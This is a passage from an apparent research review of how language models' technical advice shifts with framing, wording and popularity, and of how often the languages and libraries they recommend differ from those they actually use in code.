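"Context" also means something different here. A code repository contains facts about the job, whereas life expectancy in Japan is the same in a school essay as on Reddit. Most of these shifts therefore count against the models, while most of those between Ong and Vikati's projects don't. Technical questions are partly factual, but that may not make the answers more stable than answers to questions of taste. The two factual traits did shift less on average, with 31% of cells significant against 40% for the subjective ones. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most context-sensitive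 of the five models, shifted in 14 of its 20 cells on the factual traits and in only 19 of 40 on the subjective ones.

In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had the models choose between 50 outcomes, such as gaining money, a cure for Alzheimer's disease or a nuclear war, in the same five contexts. The overall rankings barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But an average of 61% of the outcomes per model changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. If the same is true of programming languages, close rivals such as Go and Rust might swap ranks between a blog post and a design document. In the country comparisons, asking the bare question, with no writing task, moved all five models towards richer countries relative to their own averages, so a test that uses only bare questions measures one end of the range rather than the middle.

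### Framing effects measured against a control

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested particular kinds of framing by rewriting two-option dilemmas from ethics, emergency medicine, law and personal obligations, aiming to keep the facts the same. Value-tinted narration describes the situation in a way that favours a particular value, so "a post with harmful ideology" might become "a contested idea raising an open debate". Temporal framing stresses the short-term consequences of one option and the long-term consequences of the other. Vivid framing describes one option in more concrete and active language. As a control, the researchers also paraphrased the dilemmas without any framing.

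The flip rates below are averages over three small open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Framing | Framed version | Plain paraphrase | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 41.1% | 20.3% | +20.8 |
| Temporal | 30.4% | 19.7% | +10.7 |
| Vivid | 13.3% | 14.6% | −1.3 |

Vivid rewrites changed one decision in eight, but this was no more than rewording alone changed in the control. Even the 21-point effect of value-tinted narration probably overstates the effect of everyday wording, because the framing always favoured the option that the model had not originally chosen, whereas a paraphrase favours neither option. It is also debatable whether the rewrites preserve the facts, since calling an idea "contested" does not tell a reader that it is harmful.

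A consistent adviser should give the same advice whether an action is described as having a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of not succeeding. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal claims, each with four different probabilities, and had seven models answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to a proposed action. The answer differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 21.6% (Qwen3-VL-235B) to 63.3% (GPT-4o-mini), with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 22.8%.

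Of these changes, 98% were into or out of "uncertain", and only 0.63% of cases switched between "yes" and "no". The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. A test that allowed only "yes" and "no" would have either hidden the changes involving "uncertain" or recorded them as reversals.

Random variation between runs explains little of this effect. Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on three models with more conversational prompts, running each prompt three times. The gain and loss versions disagreed in 34.3% of comparisons, while repeats of the same version disagreed in 7.1%, so the wording added about 27 percentage points.

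Loaded words also had an effect, mostly on certain models. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models political questions in matched versions, one referring to "undocumented migrants", for example, and the other to "illegal immigrants". They counted how often the model ended up on opposite sides of the issue:

| Models | Multiple choice | Open text |
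|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% |

Most of the closed-model figure comes from GPT-6 Luna, which reversed its answer in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%. Multiple-choice answers were fairly repeatable. Across five runs, each model contradicted itself on at most 10.9% of the terminology questions.

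The gap between the two formats is less certain than it appears in the table. Three of the ten tested models also judged which side each open answer took, and the open-text rate for the open-weight models ranges from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which single judge is used. Still, the average shift in stance was also larger in multiple choice for nine of the ten models. But when the question contained a political assumption, such as immigration putting pressure on public services, the shift was larger in open text for eight of the ten. A model writing freely can accept the assumption and argue from it. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also warn that the paired terms are not strict synonyms, so the models may be responding partly to a difference in meaning.

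A question can influence the answer just by naming an option. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models cases from law, medicine and finance that had a correct answer. With a neutral multiple-choice question, such as which of four legal categories a case belongs to, the models were right 55–62% of the time. Accuracy rose to 70–90% when the question named the correct option ("Is this a courts question?"). It fell to 48–62% when the question named a wrong one, although two of the nine models did slightly better than with the neutral question. The share of cases a model got right under every phrasing ranged from 1.4% to 35.2%.

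Kim and colleagues always used the model's most probable answer, so random sampling cannot explain these differences, but they didn't compare them with the effect of a rewording that named no option. In their yes-or-no tests, no model answered every version of any case correctly. This result is harder to interpret because the versions include questions like "This is not a courts question, correct?", where people also disagree about what "yes" means.

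### Which of these effects could reach technical advice?

None of these framing studies asked about programming languages, libraries or developer tools. The only effects measured directly on technical advice here are those of the question's phrasing, its language and the project. We can only judge whether the other effects also apply to technical advice, and the case is stronger for some than for others.

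Naming an option is probably the most common framing in practice. Developers often ask "Should I use Rust for this?" when they could ask which language suits the job, and nothing about the effect seems specific to law or medicine. But such a question, like "My team likes Go", may also contain information that justifies a more favorable answer. Gain and loss wording is also a strong candidate for changing technical advice, because many technical decisions involve figures that can be stated either way. For example, a migration with an 80% chance of finishing on time has a 20% chance of running late. This wording would probably shift the advice between "go ahead" and "it depends", which a study that records only the chosen tool would miss.

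Value-tinted narration can also occur in technical questions, where a user might describe the same compiler as catching mistakes early or as getting in the developer's way. So can loaded terms, such as "legacy" or "proven" for a system and "minimal" or "incomplete" for a library. The very low reversal rates of two of the closed models may not carry over to technical advice, though, since companies have less reason to train for neutrality about software.

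In software, temporal framing would usually change the question. Saying that a prototype has to work this week adds a criterion, so a model that then recommends Python over Rust is responding appropriately. Vividness had no effect beyond that of paraphrasing, so there is no vividness effect to apply to software.

A coding agent may also be less sensitive to wording than a model answering a short question, because a repository gives it many facts that stay the same however the prompt is worded. A simple experiment could test this by keeping the repository fixed, describing the existing database in the prompt as either "legacy" or "established", and checking whether the agent's choices differ more between those two descriptions than between reruns or neutral paraphrases.

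### What has reduced framing sensitivity?

Telling the model to ignore the framing has had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues instructed three models to identify both complementary probabilities and base their advice on those. Disagreement between gain and loss versions fell from 34.2% to 22.8%, still about three times the noise. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, a prompt asking for an objective evaluation raised the three small models' average flip rates from 22–32% to 51–53%. Random choices between two options would differ half the time, so the instruction may have made the answers close to random instead of making the models more responsive to the framing. Asking the models to reason before deciding also raised the flip rates.

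Hwang and colleagues did better by intervening inside the model. Their method, VALIGN, combines a prompt about relying on core values with two changes to the model's hidden state, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. One change pushes the state in a direction associated with the model's own account of its values. The other removes the directions in which temporal and vivid framing had moved it most. Overall flip rates fell as follows:

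| Model | Before | With VALIGN |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 21.1% |

The method's parts don't work well separately. On the Llama model, leaving out the removal step raised the flip rate under temporal framing to 45.6%, compared with 30.2% for the untreated model. The method also needs access to the model's internal state, so developers who use a closed model through a chat window or an API can't apply it.

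In Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, the models were right only 28–61% of the time when the question itself named a wrong option, compared with 67–85% when the question was neutral and only an accompanying premise favoured a wrong option. By analogy, asking "Which language suits this job?" should be safer than asking "Is Go the right choice?", even if the developer also mentions something in Go's favour.

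Disagreement between the gain and loss versions fell most, from 34.2% to 6.7%, when Zhang and colleagues stated both the chance of success and the chance of failure in the prompt. The remaining disagreement was about the level of the noise. This works by making the two prompts nearly the same, so the models didn't have to get better at resisting a one-sided description. Zhang and colleagues also point out that consistent advice can still be bad. For technical recommendations, the equivalent would be to rewrite each request as a standard brief, with the task, the constraints, the criteria and both sides of any risk, before asking for a recommendation. The brief would have to keep the facts that should change the answer, such as the team's existing skills, and leave out the adjectives.

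## Do models use the languages and libraries they recommend?

A model that recommends the same language under every phrasing may still use another when it writes the program. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to rank the best languages for five projects, then to start writing those projects. The language a model ranked first was the one it used most in only 7 of 40 cases.

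The study first appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and tested eight models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and four open-weight models (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and DeepSeek LLM 67B). Each request started a new session with default settings and no standing instructions.

### Advice and code for five projects

Twist and colleagues chose projects they consider a poor fit for Python: a web server handling many requests at once, a cross-platform graphical app, a low-latency trading platform, a library for running tasks in parallel, and a command-line program for system-level work. Python's interpreter makes programs slower and has traditionally stopped their threads from running in parallel, so the researchers favour compiled languages such as C, C++ and Rust for most of this work.

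The researchers asked each model 100 times to "write the initial code" for each project, which gave 4,000 responses. To get advice, they asked each model three times to "list, in order, the best languages" for the task and averaged the ranks.

| Project | Models that used Python most | Models that mostly used their first recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Graphical app | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
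| Trading platform | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Parallel-task library | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| System-level program | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| All projects | 23 of 40 | 7 of 40 |

No model ranked Python first for any of these projects, yet it was the most-used language in 23 of the 40 model-project pairs. For the trading platform, for example, GPT-4o-mini ranked Python fifth but used it every time. Rust came first in 6 of the 40 rankings and in the top five in 30, but none of the 4,000 responses used it.

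The count of seven is slightly generous because it includes two borderline cases, both on the system-level program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet split its answers evenly between C, its first recommendation, and Python, while Mistral 7B's first recommendation was "C/C++". Accepting a model's second recommendation as well would add only five matches, so near misses don't account for the gap.

### The web-server case

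GPT-4o-mini's combined ranking for the web server put Go first, Rust second, JavaScript third and Python eighth. When it wrote the code, it used JavaScript in 73% of responses, Python in 28% and Go in 2%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because a response can contain more than one language.)

Kendall's tau measures how closely the two orders agree. The three languages the model used form three pairs. JavaScript is ahead of Python in both orders, but Go is ahead of both languages in the advice and behind them in the code. One pair agrees and two disagree, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or −1/3.

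Twist and colleagues also count the languages that the model recommended but never used, and treat them as tied for last place in the usage ranking. This calls for a variant, tau-b, that corrects for ties:

tau_b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

C and D are again the numbers of agreeing and disagreeing pairs, N is the total number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in each ranking. GPT-4o-mini named twelve languages, which form 66 pairs. It never used nine of them, so 36 pairs are tied in the usage ranking. Of the other 30 pairs, 22 agree and 8 disagree, so tau-b is 14/√(66 × 30), or about +0.31.

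The same answers give a negative correlation with one method and a positive one with the other. The positive correlation largely reflects languages such as Ruby and Scala, which the model ranked low and didn't use. The model deserves some credit for avoiding them, since a program in Scala would have been further from its advice than one in JavaScript. But the raw percentages are more useful than either coefficient for judging whether the model follows its own first choice.

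### Are the two prompts the same question?

A model that recommends Go but writes JavaScript is inconsistent only if the user is asking for the same thing in both prompts. "Initial code" could mean a short demonstration for someone to read and try out. Python suits that purpose well, and a human consultant might well recommend C++ for a trading platform but sketch its logic in Python. Some of the choices are also reasonable in themselves. JavaScript was GPT-4o-mini's third recommendation, and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, was designed to handle many connections at once.

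The sketch explanation doesn't fit the wording of the prompts well, though. The researchers asked for a "high-performance" web server and a "low-latency" trading platform "that will allow scaling in the future", which doesn't sound like a request for throwaway code. The task descriptions published with the study begin with "Write the initial code". If the researchers pasted them whole into the ranking prompt, as their template implies, the models' advice was also about the initial code. The first files of a project also tend to determine its language, because changing it later means rewriting them. A model that writes Python as a sketch ought to tell the user so. Some of the models may have done this, but the analysis counted the languages of the code blocks, so a reply with Python code and a note recommending C++ for production would count as Python.

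Twist and colleagues tried other wordings of the advice prompt on a handful of projects and models, and "list the top" and "recommend the best" produced similar rankings to the original. They report no such check for "write the initial code", the wording that matters most here. A further test could easily compare it with "write a short example" and "write the first production version". The sketch explanation would be right for cases where the models switched to C++ or Rust for the production version, but hard to defend if they kept using Python. The same paper's test of prompts that ask for reasoning about the language first, discussed later, shows that the two models tested could write in the languages they recommended.

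### How repeatable are the choices?

With 100 responses per project, sampling noise within a run is small. Twist and colleagues also repeated the projects with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The language GPT-4o-mini used most for each project was the same at every temperature. It wrote the trading platform in Python every time at temperatures up to 1, and it used JavaScript for the web server in 58% to 73% of responses, depending on the temperature. Even at a temperature of 0, it wrote the web server in JavaScript in 73% of responses and in Python in 27%, so lowering the temperature doesn't always produce identical answers when a response is long.

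Qwen2.5-Coder's results are more troubling. In the main experiment, at its default temperature of 0.7, it wrote the parallel-task library in C++ in all 100 responses. In the temperature experiment, it mostly used Python, and used C++ in only 31% of responses at a temperature of 0.5 and 44% at 1. A model that uses C++ 44% of the time has practically no chance of using it 100 times in a row. Perhaps the hosting service changed how it ran the model between the experiments, or the 100 responses in the main experiment were not independent of each other. Either way, the narrow margin of error on 100 responses doesn't account for differences between batches.

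This problem doesn't change the main finding. C++ was Qwen's first recommendation for the library, so replacing the original result with the later one would lower the number of matches from seven to six and raise Python's count from 23 to 24. But the problem is a good reason to repeat such measurements on different days before treating a 100% result as stable.

### What models use when nobody names a language

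The five projects were meant to challenge the models' default use of Python, which also shows up on ordinary tasks. Twist and colleagues took six collections of programming problems, removed the problems that named a language, and used up to 200 from each collection. They asked for three solutions per problem. Depending on the model, Python appeared in the solutions to 90–97% of problems.

Python is a good choice for most of these problems, so the figure shows a strong default rather than bad judgement. Hints about the language can also weaken that default. In their 2025 preprint, the researchers gave separate results for AixBench, which was built from comments in Java code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 53.5% of its problems in Java and 38.8% in Python, and Claude 3.5 Haiku also used Java more often. The other six models still preferred Python, but for only 62–78% of the problems.

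*WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined ChatGPT conversations in which the user's first message named no language and the reply contained code. Python accounted for just over a third of that code, followed by Bash, C++, HTML and JavaScript, so the benchmark figure of 90–97% is a poor estimate of how much Python people get in practice. Real requests contain many more hints about which language to use than benchmark problems do, which probably explains much of the difference. For example, a request for a web page calls for HTML even if the user doesn't say so. When users later asked ChatGPT to switch languages, they often wanted C++, C or Java.

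### Libraries

To study library choice, Twist and colleagues gave the models 525 Python tasks from the benchmark BigCodeBench and told them to import at least one external library. All eight models used NumPy (numerical work), pandas (tables) and Matplotlib (charts) the most. In 35–45% of the tasks where a model imported NumPy, the reference solution didn't use it.

The reference solution is only one way of doing the task, so using NumPy when that solution doesn't isn't necessarily a mistake. But importing a large numerical library to average a few numbers adds a dependency for little benefit. The researchers tested whether the instruction to import a library caused the overuse. They gave GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder prompts that made external libraries optional, dropped the instruction, or told the models to use only Python's standard library unless strictly necessary. Only the last change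 clearly reduced the use of external libraries, and when the models still imported one, they chose from the same familiar set. The wording therefore affected how often the models used external libraries much more than which ones they used.

The researchers also see a lack of diversity in each model's use of only 32 to 39 different libraries across the tasks. This evidence is less convincing because the reference solutions to the same tasks use 34, though the models may well overlook good libraries.

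Models' code can also match their advice completely. For a database project that needed a layer for handling database rows as objects, all eight models ranked SQLAlchemy first and used it in 99–100% of responses. For a neural network, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked TensorFlow first and PyTorch second but used PyTorch every time. The two libraries are close competitors, so this mismatch would matter much less to a developer than a trading platform written in the wrong language.

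### Coding agents and newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison between advice and code on models from 2026. Later work has mostly studied what models use, not what they recommend. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026), for example, builds on the finding that models systematically prefer certain languages and libraries, and examines whether those preferences favour the company that made the model.

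Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, looked for default language and library preferences inside three open-weight code models. For a pair of languages or libraries, they calculated the average difference between the model's internal states for the two options, then added that difference to its states while it was writing. This made the model use the chosen option much more often when the prompt named neither, and often influenced its output even when the prompt asked for the other one. So a coding default can compete with an explicit request, at least when researchers amplify it artificially. The experiment doesn't show whether the same internal difference affects the model's advice.

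Coding agents, unlike the models in the earlier study, can see an existing project. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, analysed 26,760 sets of changes that five agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, had proposed to 1,832 public projects in four programming languages. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, which Twist and Zhang contrast with the narrow range in the earlier study. They suggest that agents choose from a broader range because they have the project's context and more autonomy.

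Much of that breadth probably comes from the projects rather than the agents. An agent that adds a file to a React app will import React because the developers have already chosen it. The comparison is also between many hundreds of projects in four languages and 525 short tasks in one. New dependencies are better evidence of what an agent chooses, but only 1.3% of the proposals added any. Those 345 proposals added 1,119 different libraries, though Twist and Zhang note that much of the variety came from a few proposals that created whole projects at once. Of the 200 Python proposals that added a dependency, 24 added the web library requests, the most common choice, and 21 added NumPy. These choices are much less concentrated than those on BigCodeBench, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

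This evidence doesn't show whether agents follow their own advice, because no one asked them for recommendations. It does suggest that the gap between what models recommend and what they use matters most at the start of a project. In an established codebase, existing choices leave agents little room to fall back on their defaults.

### The gap between stated and revealed values

Studies of values offer more evidence on how to measure such a gap, but not on its size for programming. In the study described earlier, Gu and colleagues used 23 questions about general principles, each with ten paraphrases, and 124 invented scenarios. If a model endorses a principle in 9 of 11 versions of a question and follows it in 5 of 10 scenarios, its deviation is |0.50 − 0.82|, or 0.32. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average deviation was 0.355, close to GPT-4.1's.

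Some of that is noise from small samples. With only about five scenarios per principle, a model that followed a principle 80% of the time in both settings would still show an average deviation of about 0.17. The two models also deviated on different subjects. GPT-4.1's largest average deviation was for reciprocity (0.617, against 0.288 for Gemini), while Gemini's was for a mixed group that included cooperation and the environment (0.632, against 0.321 for GPT-4.1). Each of these groups has four questions, so a few unusual ones could produce this pattern.

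How closely a model's stated preferences match its choices also depends heavily on which answers it may give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then choose between actions in dilemmas that set those values against each other. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. When the models had to pick a side in both parts, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. When they could answer "equal" or "depends" in the first part only, and the researchers ranked the values by the remaining answers, it was about 0.7. When the models could give those answers in both parts, many declined to choose so often that little was left to rank, and their correlations fell to around zero or below.

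This matters for the programming study, which asked models to rank languages even where they might have had no real preference. A model writing code, though, always has to choose one. The closest equivalent to the setup that worked best for values would be to let the model answer "Go or Rust, depending on the team" when giving advice, and to check its code only against the preferences it states firmly. Some apparent contradictions would then disappear. The use of Python instead of C++ for the trading platform probably wouldn't, because most of the models ranked Python so low.

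Under that same arrangement, stated and revealed values matched more closely in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.58 across the 16 models with capability scores. The other two arrangements showed no such relationship. This is a weak reason to hope that the gap in programming has narrowed since 2024, which would still need to be tested.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own ranking of values into its standing instructions. A few models became slightly more consistent, many became less so, and the Claude models consistently got worse. A ranking of 16 abstract values is harder to apply than a choice of language, so the result may not carry over to code. Still, a developer who agrees with a model's recommendation of Go would do better to ask for the program in Go than to assume the model will use it.

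## What happens when popularity is set aside?

A developer who suspects that a model recommends Python mainly because it is popular might add "ignore popularity" to the question. This removes a criterion, so the model may be right to change its answer. But the instruction is ambiguous, because popularity can support a recommendation in three ways.

Popularity can help a project directly, because a widely used language tends to have more libraries, more developers for hire and more answered questions online. It can also be evidence of quality, since a library that many developers keep choosing probably works. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025), a study of the Python libraries that models recommend, treats a library's stars, forks and dependent projects on GitHub as signs of how widely developers adopt and trust it. But popularity can also be mere convention, where people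 name Python because others usually do, and that alone is no reason to think Python suits the job.

In the worked example from the first section, Python won when the ecosystem counted and Rust won when it didn't. If "ignore popularity" means the ecosystem shouldn't count, the adviser should switch to Rust. If it means "don't say Python just because everyone does", the adviser should stay with Python, because its libraries would still help. If it means other people's choices shouldn't count as evidence, the adviser must assess each language directly and could choose either. So a model that switches and a model that doesn't may both have followed the instruction.

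Researchers make a similar distinction for recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, accept that a system may recommend popular films more often if those films suit the user better. They call it popularity bias only when the recommendations are more popular than the films the user has tended to watch, and a bias in the other direction when they are less popular. Programming lacks such a simple baseline, because the languages a developer used in the past may not suit the next project.

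### Do models write popular languages better?

Models were probably trained on more code in popular languages, so they might write those languages better. If so, a developer who plans to let a coding assistant write the program has another practical reason to choose a popular language, even after ruling out convention.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on libraries in *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency*. They define a technology's AI coding proficiency as how well a given model can use it to produce good code. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, to write short Python scripts with 170 named libraries, and collected 25,500 responses. Each script's overall score was the average of its scores for correctness, efficiency, maintainability, readability and reliability.

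In 57.4% of the 188 pairs of libraries that do much the same job, the library with more GitHub stars also had the higher proficiency score. We would expect 50% if popularity made no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 50.3% to 64.3%, so the advantage could be close to zero. Most gaps between rival libraries were also small, and only 11% of the comparisons passed the threshold for a significant difference, which was half a standard deviation.

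Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also found that in 86% of pairs the better library depended on the model, and concluded that developers should choose the library and the model together. But even if the two libraries in every pair were equally good and each comparison were decided by noise, the winner would differ among the six models in 97% of pairs. The models therefore agreed more often than they would by chance, and many of the disagreements may be noise between libraries that are nearly equally good.

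The scores are debatable. The researchers had another model, o1-mini, judge the code's correctness, efficiency and reliability instead of running tests on it. Claude Sonnet 4's scripts tended to do what the task asked, but it came last overall because its many error checks lowered its maintainability score. The difference of "up to 84%" in the abstract matches a single pair of GPT-4o scripts for map data. When the researchers repeated that prompt, the gap was at most about 20%.

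A low score may also be fairly easy to fix. When the prompt included a worked example that used the requested library, the average gap between rivals fell by up to 45%, depending on the model. Part of this reduction is probably a statistical artefact, because the researchers chose half of the pairs for their large original gaps. Large gaps tend to shrink when measured again and small ones tend to grow, as they did here.

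Dan Luu, an engineer who writes about benchmarking, published measurements of whole programming languages in August 2026. He argues that results from trivial tasks don't carry over to larger ones, so he set much larger tasks than those in the library study. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working through the coding agent Codex, had to write a complete decoder for the compression format Zstandard from its specification, without internet access or seeing the tests. Luu repeated this in many languages at medium and ultra effort settings.

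The ranking of languages changed with the effort setting. At medium effort, mainstream dynamic languages (which check types while the program runs, as Python does) tended to give more correct programs at a lower cost than mainstream static languages (which check types beforehand, as Rust does). At ultra effort the order was mixed, and a couple of static languages did best. Someone who tested only one setting could have reached a confident conclusion about which kind of language suits a model, but results from the other setting would have undermined it.

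Popularity had a weak to moderate positive correlation with correctness and low cost. Luu found a correlation in the same direction on a second task, reimplementing the document converter Pandoc. Obscure languages tended to do poorly on both tasks, though sometimes for narrow reasons. In Clojure, 36 of the 40 decoders written at medium effort failed tests because of one mistake in converting numbers to bytes, compared with 5 of 40 at ultra effort. A project that never handles raw bytes might not have this problem.

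Luu warns against drawing conclusions about any single language. He tested only two tasks, had to fix more than 100 faults in the setup, and expects more remain. The tests also missed some important differences. A quick check found memory errors in every Pandoc program written in C and in all but one of those written in C++. Fixing them would have made both languages considerably more expensive than Rust.

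Both studies suggest that popularity helps a little. That is a fair reason to avoid a very obscure language if a model will write the code, but it is little help in choosing between Python and Rust.

### Five polls and their options

Models do cite popularity when they recommend a language. In Opper's poll on the best language, Claude Opus 4.6, one of the four models that chose Python, described it as "consistently ranking #1 or #2 in language popularity indices" and listed better libraries, more tutorials and faster answers to questions as results. This argument treats popularity as a practical advantage, so it would still hold if the model were told not to follow convention.

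Hard Prompts' *Favourite Programming Language* asked each of eight models several times for its single favourite, and all eight named Python. The models were not given options to choose from, so a short list can't explain the result. They praised Python's readability and libraries, and several added that developers had used Python to build them.

Opper's *Given that you are plugged into an appropriate coding harness like opencode* asked six models what they would prefer to program in. (A coding harness is software that lets a model edit files and run programs.) All six, including the four that had voted for Python as the best language, chose Haskell, which has a strict type system and is far less widely used than Python.

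All six answers compare Haskell only with C, so the models were apparently choosing between those two languages, though the published page doesn't show the list of options. Their preference for Haskell over C is not evidence that they privately prefer Haskell to Python and recommend Python out of convention. The question also didn't ask them to ignore popularity.

Their main argument was that Haskell's compiler catches mistakes before the program runs, which helps a model that can read the error messages and try again. Luu's results don't support this argument, though it is plausible. He considered the claim that developers should now use a powerful language like Haskell because models make rewriting so easy, and it appeared to be false on both of his tasks.

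Opper's *If there was a way to make one of the following language* comes closer to setting popularity aside. It asked which of eight languages would lead to the best software in the long term if it could become the most used one. Rust received 10 of 11 votes and Python none, although Python was on the list. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, which had all chosen Python as the best language, switched to Rust. Opus 4.6 acknowledged that Rust is hard to learn, but argued that better tools and teaching materials would make it much easier if it were already the most used. As in its earlier answer, it treated popularity as something that brings practical benefits. But the question also asked for software that is easy to maintain and extend, and the models named these as strengths of Rust. We can't tell whether they switched because of the imagined popularity or because of these criteria.

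In Opper's *What compiled programming languages do AIs prefer and like?*, C/C++ won with six of nine votes, and Rust received the other three. Several models thought the question was about which language AI systems are built with. Grok 4.1 Fast, which had chosen Rust in two other polls, chose C/C++, partly because, it said, models see far more of it in training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose Rust, partly because developers keep ranking it highly in satisfaction surveys. Telling models to ignore popularity could therefore also remove a reason to choose Rust, if popularity means how much developers like a language rather than how many use it.

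The table shows the choices of five models that took part in at least three of Opper's polls. A dash means the model did not take part in that poll.

| Model | Best language | With a coding harness | If it became the most used | Compiled language AIs prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Python | Haskell | Rust | C/C++ |
| Kimi K2.5 | Python | Haskell | Rust | Rust |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Python | Haskell | Rust | – |
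| GPT-5.4 | Python | Haskell | – | C/C++ |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Rust | – | Rust | C/C++ |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave four different answers to four questions, but the answers don't necessarily conflict, because both the options and the criteria changed each time. The polls are undated, though the models included suggest late 2025 or 2026. In Opper's polls each model voted only once per question, so some of the changes could be sampling noise. The polls illustrate how easily a model's choice of language changes, but they can't measure how much popularity affects that choice.

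### Attempts to reduce popularity bias

No published study appears to have tested, under controlled conditions, how an instruction to ignore popularity or convention affects technical advice. The closest technical study is *Addressing Popularity Bias in Third-Party Library Recommendations Using LLMs*, by Di Sipio, Di Rocco and colleagues (2025). They asked small Llama models to recommend libraries for Java projects, and most of their prompts included the instruction "Avoid popular libraries." They also tried fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a penalty for popular libraries.

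| Setup | Precision | Recall | Share of all libraries ever recommended | Expected popularity complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, basic prompt | 0.12 | 0.08 | 26% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B, examples in the prompt | 0.47 | 0.20 | 58% | 40% |
| The same, with the penalty | 0.67 | 0.16 | 40% | 10% |
| The same, with fine-tuning added | 0.45 | 0.17 | 55% | 60% |

Precision is the share of recommended libraries that were relevant to the project, and recall is the share of relevant libraries that the model recommended. The expected popularity complement is higher when the relevant recommendations are less popular.

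These results don't show what effect the instruction about popularity had, because no two setups differ only in whether they include it. One Llama 2 setup, which used the earlier conversation in place of the list of instructions, did slightly better than the other two, but it differed from them in more than the sentence about popularity.

The penalty had a strange effect. It multiplies no fixed list of banned libraries. Instead, it gives each library a score of

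1 / (popularity + 1)

where popularity is the library's usage in the Java repository Maven. A library with 9 uses would score 0.1 and one with 999 uses 0.001, which should make the popular one less likely to appear. Yet with the penalty, the models recommended a smaller range of libraries, and the relevant ones were more popular than before. Di Sipio and colleagues call the variable a "popularity rank". If the software had used an actual rank, with 1 for the most popular library, the formula would have favoured popular libraries, but nothing in the paper confirms that this happened. They conclude that the models can't solve the problem of popularity bias, even though fine-tuning and the penalty made the recommendations more diverse overall.

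A neutral adviser would ignore popularity, but the instruction "avoid popular libraries" makes popularity count against a library. Lichtenberg and colleagues found that, without special instructions, their model already showed less popularity bias than traditional film recommender systems. When they told it to avoid mainstream films, it recommended films that were much less popular than suited its users.

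A general request for fairness can have too little effect. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for code that needed an outside service, such as speech recognition. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when a model uses all providers equally and approaches 1 when it uses only one of many. The median was 0.80, which with five providers would mean using the same one every time. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services in 98.6% of its speech-recognition answers. The models also neglected services that are popular in practice, so this is concentration rather than popularity bias. Prompts that asked for fairness mostly failed to reduce the concentration, while asking for several versions of the code worked better. A simple remedy is to ask for three versions with different providers, which leaves the choice to the developer.

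### Subtracting the effect of popularity

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines*, try to remove only part of popularity's influence on recommendations of films, CDs and books. They keep popularity's effect on which items people come across and so learn to like. They want to remove what they call conformity, the model's tendency to favour an idea just because it is common, even when nothing in the user's history supports it.

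A language model first writes short guidelines about what users seem to enjoy. A separate, smaller model then scores how well each guideline fits a user and an item. It does this twice, once with the real information and once with the user and the item left blank, so that only the item's popularity remains:

debiased score = score(user, item, popularity) − β × score(blank, blank, popularity)

The constant β sets how much of the popularity-only score to subtract. In an invented example where β is 1, a guideline that scores 0.8 with the real information and 0.7 on popularity alone keeps 0.1, while one that scores 0.6 and 0.1 keeps 0.5 and ranks higher. The language model then makes its recommendation using the guidelines with the highest remaining scores.

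Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 20 items per user, two of which the user had actually chosen. The table shows recall for its top two picks:

| Method | Films | CDs | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.192 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
| Random guidelines | 0.193 | 0.155 | 0.143 |
| Guidelines without the popularity step | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.309 |
| Full method | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.329 |

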